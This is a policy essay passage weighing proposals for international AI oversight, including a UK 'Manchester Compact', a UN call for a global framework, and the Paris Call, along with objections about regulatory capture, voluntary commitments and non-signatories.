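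The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The proposal lists these topics but so far doesn't set duties for them. But Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, so Parliament will have a specific person to question if Britain does nothing.

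António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A missed deadline would be easy to recognise, but it would be hard to say who was responsible, because every government could blame the others. Countries could reduce this problem by naming a few governments to produce a draft by a set date.

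Critics suspect that companies propose rules for their own benefit. David Sacks, who had voiced this suspicion about the September calls for a slowdown, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The history of the rating agencies partly supports the critics, since the agencies backed a law that left their ratings alone. But a rule can be good even if companies want it for selfish reasons. We can judge it by who chooses the evaluators, who pays them, and whether they can publish what they find. If developers control all three, the critics are probably right.

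A second complaint is that voluntary agreements are too weak to change what companies do. This is a serious weakness of the Paris Call, because a company under pressure from its rivals can break a vague promise with few consequences. The promise to share alerts may still be useful, because a company that has received a warning about a dangerous fault cannot easily say later that it did not know. Governments could also turn such promises into law, and critics have faulted Burnham less for lacking principles than for putting international principles before a British bill.

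The most difficult objection is that an agreement does not bind those who stay out of it. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. The countries that signed could still regulate foreign companies that sell AI within their borders, but they could not control what those companies or the American and Chinese governments developed at home. How much this matters depends on the harm. Countries can protect their own industries from losing the ability to work without AI, without waiting for everyone else, if that loss takes many adopters to cause. But if a single developer could cause a worldwide catastrophe, an agreement that leaves out the leading developers cannot prevent it, and the governments that signed should say so.
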